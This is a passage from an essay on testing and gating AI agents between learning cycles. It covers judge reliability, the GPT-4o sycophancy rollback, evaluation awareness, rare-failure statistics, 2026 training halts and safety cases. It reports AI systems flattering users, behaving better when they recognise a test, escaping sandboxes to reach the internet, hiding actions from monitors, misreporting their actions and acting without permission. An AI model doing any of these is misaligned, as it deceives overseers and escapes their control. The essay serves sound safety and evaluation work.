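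At a σ of 0.60, the loss was only 0.3 points, but this may not hold for a real judge. Random errors largely cancel out over many runs, whereas a judge that misreads the same task every time will keep favouring the same bad candidate.

### Testing checks that software has written

The generator described in *Veritas* tests each new checking program before using it. On most of the benchmarks with a scoring program, it runs the new check on a result known to be wrong, such as the unmodified starting files. If the check crashes or accepts that result, the generator gets one chance to write another. On the customer-service tasks, it only confirms that the check exists and loads.

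The developers also tried to improve the generator in a loop of 32 rounds. Each round tested one edit, and the loop kept it only if the generated checks agreed better with the official verdicts on a separate set of tasks. A filter rejected edits that named a particular task or benchmark. The loop kept only four edits. Two added general rules for writing checks, and the other two affected only benchmarks that the paper does not score.

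The evidence for the two general rules is weak. The loop accepted them in rounds 3 and 4, when an edit needed only a positive average change and no loss on any benchmark. In the last seven rounds, edits also had to pass a significance test and a confirmation run, and none did. Removing all nine of the generator's writing rules cut its agreement with the official verdicts on customer-service tasks from 0.79 to 0.25, where 0 is chance. But the developers removed the rules together, so this doesn't show how much the two from the loop contributed.

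### Who checks the trusted reference

A measurement of agreement with the official checks is only as reliable as those checks, so *Veritas* also tested them, using attempts built to be right or wrong. The known solution had to pass, and so did a copy with a harmless extra lookup. An attempt that did nothing had to fail, as did one with a missing step or a slightly wrong value. The developers also deleted parts of an official check to see whether any of these attempts would expose the deletion, and settled disagreements by hand.

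They applied this method to 146 airline and banking tasks in τ²-bench. The official checks judged every attempt correctly on 89 tasks. On another 33, the checks accepted at least one attempt with a missing step or wrong value. On the remaining 24, all airline tasks, the right solution leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that did nothing passed the database comparison.

Wang and Qi used airline tasks from the same benchmark, and their reference was mostly that database comparison. Some of the 8 attempts they counted as wrongly failed by the judge may therefore have been real failures. The 0.70 measures agreement between two imperfect checks, so the judge's real accuracy could be higher or lower.

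Cases with answers known in advance avoid the need for another reference, which someone would also have to check. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a set of checks for a scoring program. The checks caught 54 of the 57 planted defects that were confirmed to affect the program's behaviour. In *CatchBench* (2026), a bug gave every method under test a score of zero. The researchers found it because a control that should have scored correctly also got zero.

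The refunds team could do the same with a dozen short conversations. In some, the customer agrees before the cancellation; in others, the customer agrees only afterwards, or agrees to cancel a different flight. A person decides the right verdict for each conversation, and the scoring program must reach the same verdicts. The team should replay the conversations through the current logging software each time it runs this check. If it had kept only the old logs, the scoring program would still have found "agreed" in them after the live system had switched to "confirmed".

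## What a passing suite does not show

A team that starts another learning cycle after a pass relies on an argument it may never have written down:

1. The tests cover the behaviour that matters.
2. Conditions in the tests match conditions in use.
3. A serious failure would have appeared in the tests, even a rare one.
4. The agent behaves the same way in a test as it does in use.

The team's conclusion that learning may safely continue depends on all four premises, so modest doubts about each add up. If the airline were 90% sure of each premise, and the doubts were independent, it could be only about 66% sure that all four are true (0.9⁴).

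### Behaviour that no test covers

A suite contains only the tests that someone thought of and had time to write. Huo and colleagues report that only 7–8% of tests in open-source agent projects check security, speed, privacy, resilience or compliance with policy, and most of those concern security. The booking agent's suite has the same kind of gap. Suppose a learning cycle makes memory retrieval search every customer's notes instead of one customer's. The fetch-notes test still passes because the needed note is among the five returned. But the agent may start telling one customer about another's travel plans.

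The best reply is that the gate need only show that the candidate is no worse than an incumbent that customers have already used for months, not prove that the agent is safe. If the cycle changed one small thing, most untested behaviour probably stayed the same. This argument is fair for a change to the router's weights, which affect only routing. It is weaker for a prompt edit, which can affect any task, as Wang and Qi's airline experiment showed.

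### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described how an update passed its tests despite a serious fault that none of them covered. On 24 April 2025 the company began releasing a new version of its model GPT-4o to ChatGPT users, and it finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. As well as flattering people, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts.

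OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault to reinforcement learning, in which software rates a model's responses and adjusts the model to produce more of those it rates highly. The rating combines several reward signals. For this update, OpenAI had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

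Before release, the candidate went through four kinds of check:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automatic tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| A trial with a small number of users | The users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some said the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy |
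| Safety tests that could block a release | These mostly concerned harm by malicious users, and none tracked sycophancy |

OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on the testers' unease. It released the update because users in the trial had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance on the model. But the release process included no test for sycophancy or emotional reliance. Requiring every test to pass would have made no difference, since all the existing tests could have passed.

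The user trial also shows that realistic conditions are not enough. It involved real users with real questions, but its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that training had just begun to reward. A model that has learned to please people will tend to get good ratings from them, so the trial was a poor independent check.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night, which gave users some protection until engineers restored the old version. The full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours.

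OpenAI then changed its release rules so that problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, can block a release. It had previously used its tests for deception and hallucination mostly to track progress. It can now block a release on the basis of human judgement or an indirect measure alone, even if the user trial goes well. The company also added sycophancy tests, planned an optional early trial for some updates, and promised to publish known limitations even with small updates.

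If a human objection can block a change, reviewers can stop some faults that no test covers, but they will also raise false alarms. The GPT-4o testers noticed that something was off without identifying the fault. The airline could let a named reviewer hold any candidate for a week by giving a written reason, and use that week to turn the reason into a test. If the candidate passes the test and nobody can point to an actual fault, it goes ahead.

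### Conditions that differ from use

Even when a test covers the right behaviour, its inputs may not distinguish a good candidate from a bad one. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out test data. These models may still behave very differently in use.

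They illustrate the idea with a simple model of an epidemic. Let β be the number of people an infected person infects per day at the start, and D the number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, the number infected grows roughly as

I(t) = I₀ × e^((β − 1/D)t)

Early data therefore determine only the difference β − 1/D. This difference is 0.2 if β is 0.3 and D is 10 days, but also if β is 0.7 and D is 2 days. Both versions fit the first weeks equally well, but the disease eventually infects about 94% of people in the first and about 51% in the second. More data from those weeks would hardly help to choose between them.

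D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in neural networks. They trained image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The classifiers' accuracy was nearly the same on ordinary test photographs but varied much more on degraded ones, such as pixelated images. Models that detected eye disease also differed in accuracy on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data.

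Guo and colleagues' Breakout programs are a later but less exact example, because the tests that failed to separate good programs from bad ones were the model's own rather than ordinary held-out data.

Suppose two candidates for the booking agent's router both get all 200 messages in route-message right. One has learned to recognise the meaning of a cancellation, while the other mostly relies on the word "cancel". If every cancellation in the test contains that word, the results don't show which candidate is which. Only the first will correctly route a customer who writes "please call off my trip".

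The airline can look for disagreement by training several candidates in the same way and running them on recent, unlabelled messages. Where their answers differ, the suite does not determine the behaviour, and a person can label those messages and add them to it. The airline can also test difficult conditions, such as a slow database or a reply in an unexpected format, though Huo and colleagues say current agent software rarely makes this easy. Neither method can find a weakness that all the candidates share under the conditions tried.

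Safety precautions can widen the gap between tests and use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says it is responsible at present to train frontier models, the most capable ones, without live internet access. Many of these models later get wider access in their work. Good behaviour in a closed environment is limited evidence of how a model will behave with more access, so OpenAI relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, and more on the model's own behaviour and system-level controls after deployment. A team can narrow the gap by granting access in stages and retesting at each one.

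### Failures too rare to appear

A small suite can also miss a failure simply because it is rare. If an agent fails a fraction p of the time, and the trials are independent, its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

An agent that passes 300 trials without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as about 1%, because an agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing all 300. Statisticians call the general result the rule of three. After n trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

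| Independent trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 40 | About 7% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | One in a million |

The 200 runs in confirm-before-cancel repeat only 40 conversations, so a perfect score supports an upper bound on the failure rate of somewhere between 1.5% and 7%. Even that assumes the 40 conversations are a random sample of real ones. If the airline handled 10,000 possible cancellations a month, 150 customers would lose their seats each month at a failure rate of 1.5%.

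Testing alone cannot realistically bring the bound down to one in a million. At Bhardwaj's estimate of $5 to $15 for a complex run, three million runs would cost $15 million to $45 million. The airline would need 25 years of real use to gather the same evidence. The count also starts again with every learning cycle, because runs of version 17 are evidence about version 18 only if the team assumes that the change made no difference. A single failure also raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

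The team can learn more from each run by testing conversations where failure is more likely, such as those where a customer asks about a refund without agreeing to cancel. If failures are 50 times as common there as in ordinary use, 300 clean runs would suggest an ordinary failure rate of at most about 0.02%. But this estimate is only as reliable as the factor of 50, which is usually a guess.

For the worst errors, it is better to rely on an ordinary program than on the agent. The program can block any cancellation unless the customer has pressed a button naming that flight. The team can then check a few lines of fixed code instead of estimating how a language model will behave. If the agent wrongly tried to cancel in 1.5% of conversations and the program let through one bad attempt in 1,000, about 15 conversations in a million would end in a wrong cancellation. That figure assumes the two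 fail independently, which they would not if, for example, both received the wrong flight number from the database.

### Agents that recognise a test

The rule of three assumes that the agent fails as often in tests as it does in use. An agent that can tell the two apart may fail less often in tests, even without intending to deceive. A gate keeps candidates that behave well in tests, whatever they do elsewhere, so a habit of behaving well only when some feature of the test is present, such as an obviously invented customer name, can survive many cycles.

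Suppose a candidate cancels without consent in 2% of real conversations, but never in one it recognises as a test. If it recognises none of the test conversations, it has a 2% chance of passing all 200 independent runs. If it recognises 90% of the test conversations, its failure rate in the test falls to 0.2%, and its chance of passing rises to 67%.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge whether 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests or real use. The score was the chance that a model rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, below the human baseline of 0.92. Models recognized tests more easily when the transcripts showed agents at work.

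Those models are more than a year old, so the scores are weak evidence of how well current ones would do. The models were also asked directly for a judgement, and a model that can recognise a test when asked does not necessarily behave differently in one. Still, the results show that a team cannot assume its agent is unable to recognise a test.

In September 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The recommendation does not establish how often OpenAI's own models recognise tests.

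The strongest defence of the premise is to make tests hard to distinguish from live use. The airline can build its tests from recent conversations, with realistic names and a full booking database, and then check whether a separate model can tell them from live ones. If that model does no better than chance, the agent probably has few clues to tell them apart. The airline can also compare the failure rate in tests with the rate in a random sample of live conversations. A much higher rate in live use would show that the test result is misleading, even if the cause is an ordinary mismatch between the tests and live use rather than the agent recognising the tests.

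Developers can also read a model's written reasoning, which may mention that a task looks like a test. OpenAI advises hiding that reasoning from the automatic graders used in training. Otherwise, training could reward reasoning that looks good to a grader but is less useful to a human investigator. The reasoning is limited evidence because a model may omit its real reasons. In its November account, OpenAI says a model that states its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that doesn't.

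### What halted training in 2026

All four premises concern a finished version of the agent. An agent can also do harm while it learns, because it acts as it collects experience, before anyone has tested the result. In several incidents in 2026, agents in training or under test got past their restrictions and into outside systems they had no permission to use. The responses of OpenAI and Anthropic show what has stopped learning at large companies.

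In its first halts, in August, OpenAI paused internal work on its then-unreleased model Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it cited Astra's preliminary test results and a July incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. The results were strong enough that OpenAI could not rule out a "critical" level of ability in cyberattacks. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model* (2026) explains that this level covers finding and exploiting severe, unknown software flaws without human help.

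Unlike a regression test, the Astra tests raised an alarm because the model might have gained a dangerous ability. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the "High" level of such an ability needs sufficient safeguards before deployment. A model at the highest level, "Critical", also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The remedy is therefore a more secure environment, and the model itself may stay unchanged.

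Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models intended for deployment, while it strengthened its research environments and expanded monitoring. Its largest planned run stayed on hold longer because the company first wanted more evidence from smaller training runs that the model behaved as intended and that the safeguards worked. Many other workloads had to wait until engineers moved them to upgraded environments.

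Anthropic's stop was narrower. It disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It had earlier disclosed that its models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

OpenAI halted training again after an incident on 20 September. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, the company had argued that the training was safe by assuming that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The incident exposed a gap in the network restrictions. OpenAI stopped the affected run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Work could resume once the company had confirmed that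 the gap was closed and had done further red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards.

OpenAI withheld a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra, from the public because of its test results. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was less honest than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, about which actions it had taken, and worse about pushing ahead with tasks without asking for permission. Both are regressions in the sense used for the booking agent, and the second closely resembles a failure of confirm-before-cancel.

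| Halt | Trigger | What stopped | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | An incident and preliminary tests | Some Astra work, reinforcement learning on models intended for deployment, and the largest planned run | Stronger isolation and monitoring, plus more evidence of good behaviour for the largest run |
| Anthropic, disclosed in August | Followed incidents during tests | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | The pause lasted several weeks |
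| OpenAI, September | An incident during training | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Confirmation that the gap was closed, and further red-teaming |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Internal tests | The model's release | OpenAI dropped this release and planned further training from the same base model |

In these cases, incidents contributed every time training stopped, while failed behaviour tests alone stopped only a release. These cases are weak evidence of how often tests stop training, because a run that a company quietly abandons after a bad result seldom makes the news. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic also delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, and said it decided to do so independently of any incidents.

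The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra matches "block its release" in the airline's list, since learning could continue from the same base model. OpenAI had also begun to test earlier in the process, and for Astra it introduced a mandatory evaluation of the model's behaviour before wider use inside the company. This gate controls access to the model, but not whether the next round of training may start.

The September case also shows that a team must test the mechanism that stops learning. In August, OpenAI had told staff to pause suspicious activity if they could not confirm within 30 minutes that an alert was false. In September, the automatic stop did not work, and staff shut the run down by hand two and a half hours after the alert. The airline could find such a fault by periodically triggering a halt and checking that no further cycle starts.

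OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause. To test its repairs, it had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that agents escaped their enclosures, moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated across barriers meant to separate them. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses the agents found. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding their activity from its monitors, which leaves open whether a harder route exists.

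On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, said they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they had not verified the fixes.

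### Safety cases before training continues

The four premises at the start of this argument are much easier to check once someone has written them down. Engineers in industries such as aviation and nuclear power do this in a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case for the booking agent would list the test results alongside the assumptions that make them relevant, such as that the conversations were chosen at random and that the consent log works.

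Learning can then stop when an assumption on that list becomes unreliable, even if every test passes. OpenAI's September pause happened because the company could no longer rely on its assumption about internet access, though no ability had fallen below a pass mark.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new abilities make AI models harder to analyse rigorously than aircraft or nuclear plants. Its guidelines cover three kinds of protection: training that encourages the intended behaviour, isolation from outside systems, and live monitoring. They apply only to reinforcement learning, and other rules cover deployment.

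In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the journalist 卜 describes how OpenAI would decide whether a training run may go ahead. Someone other than the safety case's author looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent, which the training team has to answer. A group of senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then reviews the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. If a new problem undermines the safety case, the team has to carry out a prepared plan to pause every affected run.

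A leader's veto is stricter than a set of tests that must all pass in one respect, because a person can object to something that no test measures. GPT-4o's testers had no veto. But the leaders who have one all work for the company whose training they would delay. The guidelines partly address this by making safety part of the responsible leader's performance review and by giving auditors and an internal oversight committee access to the case.

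thezvi considers the guidelines a large improvement on current practice, but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about relying on a list of risks, which is the coverage problem again. He also wants an attempt at harmful behaviour to count as an incident even if a safeguard prevents it. The booking agent's team could adopt that idea easily. If the fixed program blocks a cancellation without consent, the customer keeps the seat, but the attempt should still turn the confirmation test red.

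By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before public release. It acknowledged that these requirements slow its releases. In a later proposal, which InfoCom reported on 1 December, OpenAI called for all developers to show that they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross an agreed threshold of ability. It suggests that the criteria for crossing the first threshold should focus on whether people can monitor the model, because it has found that monitoring gets harder as ability grows.

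The developers would first need a common way to measure ability. OpenAI favours using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that it is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published values on internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. The proposal also does not specify who would enforce the thresholds.
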